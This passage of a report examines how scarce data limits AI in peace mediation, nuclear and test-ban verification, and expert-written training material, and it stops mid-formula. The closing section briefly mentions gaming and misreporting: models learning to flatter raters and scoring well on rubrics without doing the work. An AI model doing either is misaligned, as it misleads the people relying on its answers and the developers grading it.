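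Agencies also divide secrets into compartments, and even people with high clearances can see only some of them. A single model that reads documents can serve everyone, because the software can fetch only the files each user is cleared to see. But a model trained on ten compartments is safe only for someone cleared for all ten. An agency would need up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 separately trained versions to match every possible combination of clearances. In practice it would probably train on a few broad collections and leave out the most closely held material, even though a minister may need exactly that material in a crisis.

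Skills trained into a model are also harder to transfer to the next one. When the Pentagon replaced Anthropic's models, it could keep its files where they were and connect new models to them. If it had trained Claude on those files, it would have had to repeat the training with each new supplier and whenever a better general model came out.

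## Whether AI mediators need records of real negotiations

Unlike a minister's adviser, who works for one side and can ask it what it wants, a mediator has to find terms that two or more hostile parties will accept while each hides from the others how much it would concede. An AI mediator would have to learn how people bring such parties to agreement, but most of the evidence is in private notebooks and sealed files, or was never written down.

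### What the public record leaves out

Treaty texts are the easiest part of the record to get. Dialogue Action's *Peacebuilding & AI* (2025) mentions a University of Edinburgh collection of more than 2,000 peace agreements since 1990, coded under 225 headings. Speeches are public too, but they contain what a government wants people to hear. People who write memoirs present themselves favourably. Archived records are franker but can take decades to be published, and the US State Department has up to 30 years to publish its main foreign policy records. The roughly 250,000 American cables that WikiLeaks began releasing in 2010 were more recent, but they described events only as American diplomats saw them.

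These sources rarely include private offers, corridor conversations or each side's *reservation point*, the worst deal it would accept. Even a signed agreement may not show how a dispute was settled, because the dispute may still be unresolved. PeaceRep, which runs the Edinburgh collection, classes a recent agreement between Armenia and Azerbaijan as mainly a framework for further talks. It classes all five agreements that Thailand and Cambodia reached in 2025 as ceasefires or related texts.

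Talks that fail often leave no public text at all, which biases what a model can learn. Suppose that one round of talks in four succeeds, and that 80% of the successful ones had a back channel, a secret line between the two leaders' aides. Whether back channels help depends on a number that the successes don't contain:

chance of success with a back channel = (share of successes that had one × overall success rate) ÷ share of all talks that had one

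In a hypothetical set of talks, 25% succeeded, and 80% of the successes had a back channel. If 40% of all the talks had one, the success rate was 50% with a back channel and 8% without. If 90% had one, the rates were 22% with and 50% without, and back channels look harmful. A model trained only on the successes would have the same training data in both cases.

Mediators have good reasons to keep the missing material private. If a government would accept a buffer zone up to 20 km wide and a rebel army would settle for 12 km, a mediator who knows both limits can suggest 16. But if the government learned the rebels' limit, it would offer 12, so the rebels will reveal it only to someone they trust to keep it secret. Leaks can also put people in danger. *Using Large Language Models for Humanitarian Frontline Negotiation* (Ma, Su and colleagues, 2024) warns of this risk in talks with armed groups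 over access for aid. The secrecy has to outlast the talks, because if mediators gave their notes to AI developers once a war was over, the parties to the next war would probably tell them less.

### What developers use instead

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, relied on public texts for *Machine Learning Meets War Termination*, which connected commercial language models to 333 peace agreements from 1989 to 2018 and 79 news articles about possible talks on Ukraine. The models looked up relevant passages while answering and did not train on them. When asked for draft settlements, they produced a "minimalist" one in which Russia withdrew its forces from Ukraine and Ukraine received no security guarantees. The most ambitious draft included a mutual defence pact between Russia and Ukraine. Both drafts contain the kinds of clauses found in peace agreements,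 but it is hard to imagine the two governments signing either.

CSIS's Ukraine peace simulator adds expert opinion about what each side would accept. *Strategic Headwinds*, also from CSIS, explains that a user builds a deal from 20 items covering territory, security, economics and justice. Specialists, some of them close to the negotiations, scored from 0 to 10 how well each item would satisfy Ukraine, Russia, the United States and Europe, and how willing each would be to bargain over it. The simulator then shows whether any party would probably walk away from the deal. IADS's *AI models could help negotiators secure peace deals* (2025), a summary of an article in The Economist, describes a larger database of 374 agreements and says the project also used data from games played by experts.

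The walk-away levels are still guesses. If the experts set Russia's at 5 when it is really 7, the simulator will count deals as acceptable that Russia would reject, and another thousand treaties wouldn't correct the mistake.

Other developers use the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Players can break the promises they make in private messages. Unlike real diplomacy, online games leave a full record of what everyone said and have rules that determine who won.

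Researchers can also pay members of the public to act out a dispute, or have trained negotiators play a more realistic one. In a typical training exercise, each side gets secret instructions with its aims and limits, so the researchers know what the players were hiding and how good a deal was possible. That makes role-play by professionals probably the best of these substitutes. However, the players don't face the risks that real negotiators can face, such as losing an election or being shot for giving up a province.

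### Evidence from games and staged disputes

Records of play are useful in the game of Diplomacy. Meta's system Cicero combined a language model with strategic planning and competed successfully against people in 2022. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label eight tactics, such as building rapport and sharing information, in about 4,000 games between humans. Players who used any of the eight tended to gain more supply centres that game year. Discussing moves had the strongest correlation with gains, at 0.24, which corresponds to about 6% of the variation. Some of this correlation may arise only because keen players both write more and play better.

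Li's team then gave three small models 1,000 situations from real games and compared the models' messages with the human players'. A model distilled for reasoning in maths and coding wrote the least like the humans. Further training on 18,420 messages from players who went on to gain territory brought all the models closer to human style, especially in rapport, compliments and apologies. So records of negotiation can teach something that training on maths doesn't. But sounding like a person is a different skill from getting an agreement, and the researchers didn't test whether the retrained models won more often.

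Staged disputes come closer to mediation. Hale, Kim and colleagues, in *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, used a collection of online role-plays in which a buyer and a seller argue over a basketball shirt that wasn't the one the buyer expected. GPT-4 read each conversation as it unfolded and scored the need for a mediator from 1 to 10. Its scores averaged 5.5 in disputes that ended in deadlock and 3.2 in those the parties resolved. The researchers also asked untrained people to read the conversations and write a message where they would step in. When 106 raters compared these messages with GPT-4's without knowing which were which, 71 preferred GPT-4's and 35 preferred the ones people wrote.

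Those raters were bystanders, and the disputants never saw either message. For a second study, Hale's team recruited novices to mediate 98 live disputes between buyers and sellers. The parties settled 81% of the time when the mediator spoke up and 77% when the mediator stayed silent. That difference could easily be due to chance, so human novices are a low standard for judging AI mediators. The mediators also had a higher opinion of their help than the parties did, which is a reason to be careful about training AI on mediators' memoirs.

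The team then checked when GPT-4o would have intervened in the same conversations. Deadlock was less common where the human's timing had been closer to GPT-4o's (11% versus 29%). This could be because GPT-4o has good timing, but it could also be because calm disputes give neither a person nor a model much reason to intervene, and probably settle anyway. Hale and colleagues accept that someone still has to try an AI mediator with two live disputants. The models they used are also well behind today's.

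### Advice on real conflicts

The Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), a peacebuilding organisation, tested whether commercial models give sound advice about real conflicts. *AI on the Frontline* (Freeman and Bussemaker, 2025) describes how IFIT's researchers gave six models three scenarios, one each from Syria, Sudan and Mexico. Two teams of five scored every answer from 0 to 10 on ten points of good practice, such as warning about risks, and IFIT treats a total of 50 out of 100 as a pass. IFIT repeated the test with the same scenarios in August 2026 and published the results in *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026).

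| Model | 2025 score | 2026 score |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 24.8 | 47.0 |
| Claude | 22.3 | 42.0 |
| Grok | 32.1 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek | 20.7 | 31.6 |
| Gemini | 37.8 | 30.6 |
| Mistral | 23.3 | 30.2 |
| Average | 26.7 | 37.1 |

The models' worst failing in 2025 was that they hardly ever asked questions before giving advice. They averaged 0.18 out of 10 for checking the context and 0.06 for checking what the user wanted to achieve. IFIT then added a paragraph of instructions to the Syria and Mexico scenarios. According to IFIT's *Simple Upgrades to LLM Prompts Could Mitigate AI's Main Weaknesses* (2025), the average score rose by 17.3 points, but only ChatGPT (59.7) and DeepSeek (50.3) passed. About 11 of the 17.3 points came from better checks on context and goals and better warnings about risk.

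One paragraph of instructions therefore improved the scores more than a year of new models did (10.4 points). The comparison is tilted in the paragraph's favor, because IFIT based it on its own scoring criteria and left out the Sudan scenario. Still, if a model asks sensible questions when told to, it didn't need secret transcripts to learn how. Much of the failure in 2025 came from the models' default behavior, which developers can change without new data. The test can't show whether missing records caused the rest, and it measures good practice rather than whether mediation led to peace.

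Ma and colleagues found a more modest use for AI in preparation. They had GPT-4 fill in standard planning templates for two real, anonymised aid negotiations, which took seconds rather than the hours or days the negotiators had needed. They compared its output with practitioners' work in one of the two cases. The texts scored as very similar on an automatic measure of meaning, though such measures give high scores to most texts on the same subject.

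In interviews, 13 experienced negotiators liked the idea of AI help with long documents and fresh arguments, and some already used ChatGPT. They also worried about confidentiality and Western bias, and thought that software would miss the human side of the work. One described the key part of the job as touring the region to meet different groups. If so, even a complete archive would leave out much of what negotiators know, because they learned it in unrecorded conversations. The researchers who interviewed them add that negotiators would have to take notes more systematically for AI tools to work well, and might resent the extra work.

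### How little the existing tests cover

There is little public research on AI in diplomacy. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) screened 79,954 papers and other records published from 2018 to April 2026 and found 12 that evaluated AI on statecraft. Seven used substitutes for real statecraft, such as the board game Diplomacy and the computer game Civilization. The other five concerned real-world statecraft and covered military decision support, war games, escalation, territorial disputes and ethical choices. None of the five was about mediating between two parties.

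The search relied mostly on titles and abstracts, so it will have missed some work, and governments may run secret tests. Pozniak and Sania think the gap exists partly because the most relevant data come from real diplomacy, which states are least willing to disclose. They also doubt that games can fill it, because a game has fixed rules, whereas negotiators can dissolve the institutions that enforce theirs. Most tests also reduce success to one or two numbers, such as price, and ignore whether an agreement lasts.

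### Records to learn from, positions to mediate with

An AI mediator could lack past records, which is a data bottleneck, or the parties' current positions, which is an access bottleneck. In the buffer zone example, training a model on every diplomatic archive in the world would not reveal that this government will accept 20 km and these rebels 12. If both sides disclosed those limits, a model could propose 16 km without having been trained on any archive. But it might lack the skill to get them to disclose their limits, or the judgement to wait a week before making the proposal.

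Records of past negotiations can't replace knowledge of the parties' current positions, though they may help a model guess them. Secret intelligence might reveal one side's limit, but a mediator who used it would look like a spy. The parties themselves have to disclose their positions, so an AI mediator's usefulness depends heavily on whether they would confide in it.

### Whether parties would confide in an AI mediator

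There is little direct evidence on this. Ma and colleagues found that aid negotiators had become more comfortable with ChatGPT but still understood its privacy policies poorly. Warring parties have more to lose. A rebel leader might reasonably assume that an American company's logs could end up with American intelligence. Dialogue Action describes a possible world with one pool of data and models for the United States and its allies and another for China and its allies, in which parties choose the tools that favour them.

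A locally run model that both sides had inspected would remove some of these fears, and Ma's team recommends looking into such models. Software might even be more discreet than a human mediator, who cannot forget on request. The parties could run the model on a machine they guard jointly, enter their limits, learn only whether a deal is possible, and then destroy the machine.

Secrecy doesn't make people honest, however. Hoping for a better deal, the government might enter 14 km instead of 20, and the rebels 18 instead of 12. The machine would then report that no deal is possible, even though their real limits leave 8 km of room for one. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that this problem has no complete solution. If a buyer and a seller have private limits and neither can be sure that a deal exists, no voluntary procedure can find every worthwhile deal without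 an outside subsidy. Repeated use of the machine would also reveal the secret limits. If the rebels' limit were a whole number from 1 to 16, the government could find it with four entries by halving the range each time.

A skilled mediator overcomes some of this by building trust over months. Dialogue Action argues that parties at war rarely make simple cost-benefit calculations, and that an ideal solution from outside seldom works because they need to develop their own. For now, an AI system seems more likely to get confidential positions from a human mediator whom both sides already trust than from the parties themselves.

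### Where the missing records could come from

Governments hold many records of past negotiations, and some people want them to use these to train AI. *AI-Powered Diplomacy* (Slunkin, 2025), written by a former diplomat, proposes that the State Department build negotiation models from cables, treaty texts and the records of both failed and successful talks, starting with declassified files. The records of failed talks are the most valuable of these because they would correct the bias towards successes. According to Dialogue Action, the US Army War College has begun a similar effort with its own archives.

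Files that are still sealed could go into a trusted research environment like the one planned for pathogen data, though the trained model might then have to stay there too. That would be acceptable for an AI that advises a foreign ministry but awkward for a mediator. Dialogue Action argues that both parties need full access to the data behind an AI tool to trust it, and they can't inspect a sealed archive. One ministry's files also show only its side of the talks. Two former enemies could pool their papers on a long-settled dispute, which would show what each hid from the other.

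Negotiations can be simulated without records of real ones. Slunkin suggests having two AI agents, each imitating one side, negotiate thousands of times, and imagines the system reporting that a certain package raises the chance of a deal by 34%. That figure would be far too precise, because the agents would be based only on public sources and their developers' assumptions, and running them more often would repeat the same errors.

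A simulated president's willingness to use force could also depend on which model plays the part. CSIS asked eight models tens of thousands of questions about crises, and Michigan Public's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* reports that some chose force in fewer than 17% of scenarios and others in up to 45%. Simulations are better for practice, or for suggesting options that a person then checks. Developers could also pay former diplomats to play the parts.

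### Transcripts without grades

If a developer got all the transcripts of real negotiations, it could train a model to imitate mediators, including their mistakes. Training the model to outperform them would also require data on which of their choices worked, which is much harder to get than a record of what they said.

The result of a peace deal takes years to appear. Dialogue Action cites research that agreements last seven years on average before fighting resumes. People also disagree about what counts as success, since a deal may stop the killing but leave a warlord in power. Nobody can rerun the talks to see what would have happened without a particular proposal. Even ceasefire violations are hard to count. Monitors in Ukraine between 2014 and 2018 found that one incident could look like several when more than one sensor picked it up.

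There are also too few cases. Suppose a tactic raises the chance of success from 25% to 35%, which would be a large benefit. For a fair trial with an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level,

talks needed in each group ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

If a tactic raises the share of talks that reach agreement from 25% to 35%, detecting the effect with 80% power at the 5% significance level would take records of about 325 talks with the tactic and 325 without it. The Edinburgh collection has more than 2,000 peace agreements, but many come from the same peace processes, and it leaves out talks that ended without an agreement. Mediators may also save their boldest tactics for the least promising cases, which would make those tactics look less effective than they are.

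So the lack of graded outcomes is probably a harder limit than the lack of transcripts. A government could declassify its transcripts next year, but it could not shorten the seven years or add several hundred wars to the record. Human mediators face the same limit because they have learned from the same few cases, so an AI system might match them without ever having good evidence of how to surpass them.

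Developers can grade parts of the work sooner. Pozniak and Sania suggest splitting diplomacy into small tasks with their own tests, such as mapping each party's interests or flagging an ambiguous clause, and comparing people alone, models alone and the two together. Role-play with secret instructions would also let developers test whether a model can work out each side's real limit from what the players say. Training on grades like these could make a model a very good assistant to a mediator, without any sealed records. The training signal would be weakest for choosing which deal to propose and when.

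## How access to sensor and inspection data limits AI in treaty verification

Verifying an arms agreement produces far more data than mediating one, because cameras and seismometers run all year and inspectors write regular reports. But the inspected state controls much of this data, and other governments can withhold much of the rest.

### Which steps need a state's permission

Suppose a country declares that one of its plants makes only fuel for power stations. Inspectors collect data such as camera footage, uranium measurements and satellite images, and compare it with the declaration. They look for anomalies, for example a container that moved on a day when the plant reported no work, and visit the plant to find the cause. Somebody then judges whether the country has broken its promise.

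AI is most useful in the middle of the verification process, for comparing large amounts of material and finding anomalies. It can also suggest where to inspect and gather the evidence for a judgement. But the country being inspected largely controls access to the data. It writes the declaration, the cameras are in its buildings, and its officials decide whether to let inspectors in. Satellite imagery is the main exception, since nobody needs permission to photograph a site from space.

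For now, people make the final judgement in nuclear verification. Under a system known as safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, the IAEA's report on a January 2025 workshop, concludes that AI cannot replace the agency's analysts and inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions.

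How much an AI developer can learn from verification data depends on who controls them.

| Source of data | Who receives the data | Who can train AI on them | What can stop the flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | The agency, under confidentiality rules | The agency and trusted partners | The inspected state bars inspectors or disconnects equipment |
| Test-ban monitoring | All member states | Member states, and researchers with approved projects | A host country's stations stop transmitting |
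| Commercial satellites | Paying customers | Customers, within their licences | The seller or its government withholds images |

### Safeguards inspections

IAEA staff carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities in 2024. The agency's agreements with states oblige it to protect the confidential information it obtains, so an outside developer can't freely download its camera footage. The AI company Atomic Canyon's partnership with the agency concerned unclassified information such as publications, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

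The clearest measured gain comes from a tool that inspectors train themselves. European Commission scientists built it for Euratom, the EU's nuclear inspectorate, according to the Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026). The tool can cut the number of camera events that inspectors must review closely in a six-month period from 700 to 11, and the centre says it still finds everything that matters.

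Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance*, explain that one large model would not work because no existing model recognised the relevant objects, facilities differ too much from one another, and labelling footage takes a long time. Instead, they start with a general vision model and add a small yes-or-no classifier for each camera and area of interest. The software selects the images whose labels would be most useful for training, an inspector labels them, and the software extends the labels to similar images.

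General capability therefore reduces how much local data inspectors need, but somebody still has to show the system what matters at each camera. The 98% reduction measures labour saved. The tool looks for periods when relevant activity may have taken place, and most of that activity is presumably routine handling, which happens often enough to supply examples. The tool could perform quite differently against a plant operator who was trying to hide something.

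Newer models may need fewer labels. Attendees at the IAEA workshop heard that models trained on both images and text can give useful results with few or no examples. *FatCat* (Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of such models during a training exercise. The team processed the images overnight and showed the results on the last day. Participants liked searching by typing a description, but this is a much easier task than finding a diversion.

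The agency also looks for activity that a state has not declared. It acquired 1,768 satellite images in 2023, up from 556 in 2017 (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, 2024). Software can compare two images of a site and mark changes, such as a new building, for an analyst to check against the state's declaration. But labelled examples of suspicious sites are scarce, and some past investigations of undeclared activity began with a tip from outside the agency, often from a state's intelligence service.

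Better analysis helps much less when inspectors stop receiving data. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond Access* (2026) argues that the real test of safeguards comes when inspectors cannot reach a site, equipment stops transmitting or records no longer arrive. Iran is a current example. The IAEA (2026) warns that the longer it cannot verify the country's declared nuclear material, the greater the risk that it cannot rule out diversion. An AI system could search existing footage more thoroughly, but the uranium may have been moved since the cameras last recorded it.

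### The test-ban network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) is much more open. Its monitoring system has more than 300 facilities that detect vibrations in the ground, sea and air or that sample the air for radioactive traces. CTBTO staff in Vienna send both raw and analysed data to member states, which own the data and decide for themselves whether an event was a nuclear explosion.

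Outside researchers can use the data for approved projects through the CTBTO's virtual Data Exploitation Centre. The contracts are free, and the CTBTO's *For Researchers and Experts* lists better machine learning for detecting events among the permitted purposes. This access has led to progress. In 2013 Nimar Arora, Stuart Russell and Erik Sudderth reported that NET-VISA, their statistical program for combining signals from many stations, missed about 60% fewer events than the software then in use. Most of these events were natural, so the result shows better detection, which is only part of recognising a bomb.

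Even this network depends on the countries that host its stations. In August 2019, several Russian stations that sample the air for radioactivity stopped transmitting in the days after a fatal explosion at a Russian missile test range. The treaty also allows on-site inspections, but only once it enters into force, which it hasn't.

Very small nuclear explosions are harder than large ones to distinguish from other events, which matters when countries dispute whether a test took place. American and Chinese officials have met quietly this year to discuss US allegations that China has resumed testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Open Nuclear Network's *ONN at CTBTO Science and Technology Conference 2025* points out that commercial satellites can add evidence about a test site, but satellites can't collect samples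 from a test tunnel.

### When satellite images disappear

A satellite's owner can stop selling its images, even though an inspected state can't keep the satellite from passing overhead. In March 2025, during a political quarrel with Ukraine, the United States temporarily suspended Ukraine's access to a US government service that supplied images from the company Maxar. Ukraine was an American partner and was at war at the time.

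A larger cut-off followed in 2026, during the US-Israeli war with Iran. Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters on 4 April that Planet Labs would indefinitely withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict region, after the US government asked all satellite imagery providers to do so. According to The Wire, the restriction also applied retroactively to images taken since 9 March. Planet said it would release some images case by case for urgent needs. KeepTrack, a satellite-tracking site, stresses that the US government requested the restriction but did not order it.

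The images had been useful for checking what governments said. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, describes how reporters used satellite pictures and videos to conclude that an American missile had probably hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran. It adds that Vantor, the new name for Maxar's imagery business, was also limiting access. An expert quoted in *'It probably will start a precedent'* thought this was the first time a company had withheld images of such a large region.

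An international body that relied on American companies for its images would need American consent to get them, even when the companies' satellites could see the site. If that consent were withdrawn, AI analysis would suffer immediately, because archived images can't replace current ones. Buying from companies in several countries would help, as would owning satellites. Arms treaties have traditionally banned interference with the other side's satellites, but such a ban does not oblige a private company to sell its images.

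### What still flows between the United States and Russia

New START, the last treaty limiting the US and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It provided for 18 inspections and two data exchanges a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* reports that each side also shared recordings of flight data from up to five of its missile tests a year.

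Most of this had stopped long before the treaty ended. Inspections paused in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In early 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped sending data, notifications and flight recordings, and the United States did the same in response, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

Notifications of ballistic missile launches outlasted these exchanges. Morić and Korda (2025) note in *Inspections without Inspectors* that the two countries were still sending them to each other that November, under a separate 1988 agreement. That agreement did not expire with New START, so the notices may well have continued. They help prevent false alarms about an attack, but they don't reveal how many warheads either side has.

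Nothing has replaced the treaty. In February Christopher Yeaw, a senior US official, said he knew of no informal agreement to keep its limits, RFE/RL reported. On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their declaration, which appears in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), does not mention inspections or data. The three set no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

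Each side can still learn a good deal from its own satellites and other secret sensors. Without inspections, American officials judged that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and may have exceeded it slightly. Inspectors could have given a firmer answer for any one missile, because they were allowed to count its warheads.

Morić and Korda propose recovering some of this information from space. The two countries would open missile silos when a satellite passed over, paint codes on mobile launchers and bombers, and perhaps uncover the cones on top of a missile so that the other side could count them. AI would help find and classify aircraft in the images. The proposal seems practical for counting launchers, but satellite images can't show whether a cone holds a nuclear warhead or is a decoy. It also requires the inspected country to cooperate by opening its silos.

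### Why so few alarms would be real

An AI system for detecting treaty violations has very few past cases to learn from. Few states cheat, some that do are never caught, and governments keep many details secret. Parada and colleagues add that a state could take many different routes to a weapon, so a new violation may not resemble earlier ones.

Rarity also makes alarms hard to interpret. Suppose that one case in 1,000 is a violation, and that a system flags 95% of violations and 2% of innocent cases. In an average 1,000 cases it will flag 0.95 violations and 19.98 innocent cases, so

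chance that an alarm is real = 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 19.98) = 4.5%

About 21 in 22 alarms would be false, so only about 4.5% would indicate real violations. Catching every violation would raise that share only to 4.8%, but cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% would raise it to 49%.

A second check of the same quality would raise the chance from 4.5% to 69% if its errors were independent of the first system's. That independence is why an inspection is so valuable after an alarm. An inspector can go inside the building, whereas another AI model studying the same satellite images would probably make many of the same mistakes as the first.

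Developers can measure false alarms fairly easily because innocent cases are plentiful. If a system raised no alarms in 3,000 innocent cases, developers could be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate was at most about 0.1%. To be equally confident that it catches at least 95% of violations, they would need to test it on 59 real violations without a miss.

No verification body has nearly that many recent cases. The test-ban network has detected all six declared nuclear tests this century, according to *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2025). If those six were a random sample, they would show with 95% confidence only that the network detects at least 61% of tests. The actual evidence is stronger, because seismologists understand the physics and can test the sensors on earthquakes and mine blasts. They also have records from some of the more than 2,000 tests before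 1996. The Seismological Society of America's *Seismologists Are at the Heart of the Next 30 Years* (2025) reports fewer than a dozen tests since then. Analysts who look for hidden enrichment plants have no comparable archive.

Small datasets can also mislead developers about how good a system is. *Testing and Evaluation of Data Analytic Approaches for Nonproliferation* (Anderson, Stewart and colleagues, 2023) warns that teams often test a system repeatedly on the same few examples and adjust it each time, which inflates its score. It also describes a model that analysed spectrograms, which are pictures of how a signal's frequencies change over time. The model classified a spectrogram as "curtains", a category it had learned from ordinary photographs, although it seemed to focus on the vertical stripes that an expert would look for.

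### Simulated violations

Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, created an image collection called Limbo to make up for missing examples. It mixes real and computer-generated images of containers for uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants use. The paper on Limbo, *Data Validation Experiments with a Computer-Generated Imagery Dataset for International Nuclear Safeguards*, explains that public images of such objects are rare.

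This approach suits objects with a known shape. Violations are harder to simulate, because the designer has to guess how somebody would cheat, and a real cheat would look for a method nobody had guessed. Suppose a system catches 95% of simulated violations but only 50% of real ones. With the same false alarms as before, the chance that an alarm is real falls to 2.4%, and half the violations go unnoticed, though the developer would see only the 95% figure. The IAEA workshop therefore recommended experimenting with synthetic data and testing how well it works in real conditions.

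A cheater can also tamper with the evidence. Parada and colleagues recall that a Swedish state agency once hid a government headquarters in aerial photographs by covering it with trees and fields, and they warn that AI makes such forgeries easier. Staged violations at a working plant, such as moving a dummy container without telling the analysts, would provide more realistic test data than computer-generated images. But the plant's owner and government would have to agree.

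### Checking a fact without seeing the secret

States often refuse inspections because an inspector might learn something unrelated to the treaty. For example, a detailed radiation measurement could confirm that an object is a warhead but also reveal its design.

Inspectors have long had ways to check weapons while limiting what they see. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) mentions two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and SS-25, that looked the same from outside, although a 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons outside the closed canister, because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one.

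An *information barrier* goes further by hiding the measurement. A sealed device takes a detailed reading, checks it against a rule both sides have agreed on, such as a minimum amount of plutonium, and shows only a green or red light. The host must be sure that the device reveals nothing else, and the inspector must be sure that the host has not rigged it to show green.

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method in which the device never records the secret at all. An inspector wants to know whether an object matches a genuine warhead. If the genuine warhead would add c counts to a detector, the host secretly loads the detector beforehand with M − c counts, where M is a number both sides know. After the measurement,

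reading = (M − c) + c = M

If the object matches, every detector reads M, apart from random noise, and the inspector learns nothing about c. If it doesn't match, some readings differ from M. The host could try to cheat by loading one set of detectors to suit a fake, so the inspector randomly chooses which set to use on the object and which on the genuine warhead. A host who did this would have a 1/2 chance of escaping detection in each round and a 1/32 chance of escaping it in all five.

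These methods ease the access bottleneck because a government can agree to an inspection without giving up its secrets. Inspectors still need access to the object and to a warhead they trust is genuine, and the methods cannot detect a warhead that the host has hidden elsewhere. Negotiators have to decide how much intrusion to accept for a given level of confidence. VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna, had 25 participants practise this in a simulated negotiation over warhead verification (VCDNP, 2026).

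Information barriers worsen the data bottleneck for AI developers because they show inspectors only a pass or fail result and withhold the radiation measurements. Even a thousand inspections without cheating would produce only passes, with no radiation data to train on. A developer could put an AI model inside the barrier to make a subtler decision than a simple rule can, but both sides would then have to trust a model that is much harder to examine.

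### Verifying limits on AI itself

Treaties that limited AI development would face a similar problem with data. Inspectors might need to know where the advanced chips are, how much power they use and which computations they run, but companies and governments would want to keep their models' weights secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites a cryptographic method that can prove that a particular model produced a given answer. One proof took 803 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, so checking every answer from a large data centre would take a lot of computation.

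Nuclear inspectors can measure radiation or count missiles, but no accepted instrument measures whether an AI system is dangerous. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) recommends starting technical work on verification now, even if a treaty seems unlikely, and proposes an exchange between verification experts. This work could at least identify which records future inspectors would need, while companies can still choose to keep them.

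### Whether better AI can replace consent

Better sensors have sometimes made consent to inspections less important. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the American and Soviet positions on a complete test ban differed only in the number of on-site inspections a year. The United States wanted seven and the Soviet Union would accept three. That summer they agreed to ban tests in the air, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the other's territory, but not underground tests. Both countries later observed the SALT II limits on missiles and bombers until 1986 without on-site inspections, relying on satellites and other intelligence.

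AI could extend this list by making it practical to monitor every known silo field and air base each day, or to notice a new one early. Governments might then accept limits on large, visible weapons without the inspections they would once have required. UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, suggests that states could start by keeping voluntary promises in ways that anyone with satellite images can check.

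But even a more capable system couldn't tell a warhead from an identical-looking decoy, or recognise a centrifuge hall under an ordinary roof unless its power lines, deliveries or waste heat revealed it. In such cases, inspectors have to enter the site or the state has to allow a sensor inside.

Refusing an inspection is evidence of a violation, but rarely conclusive. Suppose that innocent states refuse 10% of requested inspections to protect other secrets, and that cheats refuse 80%. A refusal then multiplies the odds of a violation by eight. After the alarm in the earlier example, it would raise the chance of a violation from 4.5% to 28%, which most governments would consider too low for sanctions or an attack. States are also reluctant to request inspections. The treaty banning chemical weapons lets members demand an inspection at short notice, but none had taken place as of 2021, according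 to the arms control research cited in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

Better AI may make governments less willing to consent to monitoring. A government might share a camera feed from a plant today because a human viewer would learn only that a door had stayed shut. If an AI system could combine that feed with delivery records and satellite images to estimate the plant's output, the government would have a reason to switch the camera off. Negotiators may therefore have to agree on what inspectors' AI systems are allowed to infer as well as what inspectors are allowed to see.

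## Whether paid experts can supply the missing data

The owner of camera footage from a nuclear plant can refuse to share it. But much of what AI systems lack is known by lawyers, biologists and former diplomats, many of whom will share it for an hourly fee. If developers can buy a skill this way, withholding an archive may only make the skill more expensive, not prevent them from getting it.

Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) names Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing among the companies that recruit bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors to help AI developers improve their models.

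### From an expert's hour to a better model

Experts produce four main kinds of training material. They write worked answers, which the model learns to imitate. They pick the better of two answers from the model. The Verge's feature *Feeding the machine* calls this a crude signal, because a model can learn to flatter people instead of checking its facts. Experts also write marking guides, or *rubrics*, which split a good answer into statements that a grader can check one at a time. And they help design *practice environments*, simulated workplaces in which a model acts and gets a score.

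When a lawyer applies to Mercor, an AI system conducts an interview and Mercor's staff review it, according to Fortune (2026). Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) adds that contractors work under strict non-disclosure agreements. The lawyer might write a task, such as drafting a brief from a folder of documents, and a rubric with ten criteria. A second lawyer may try the task without seeing the answer, to confirm that it is possible. Engineers then look for ways to get a high score without doing the work. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter and repeatedly heard that this kind of cheating was a top concern.

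Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, describe the training itself. The model attempts each task 16 times. Another model checks each attempt against the rubric, and

reward = criteria met ÷ total criteria

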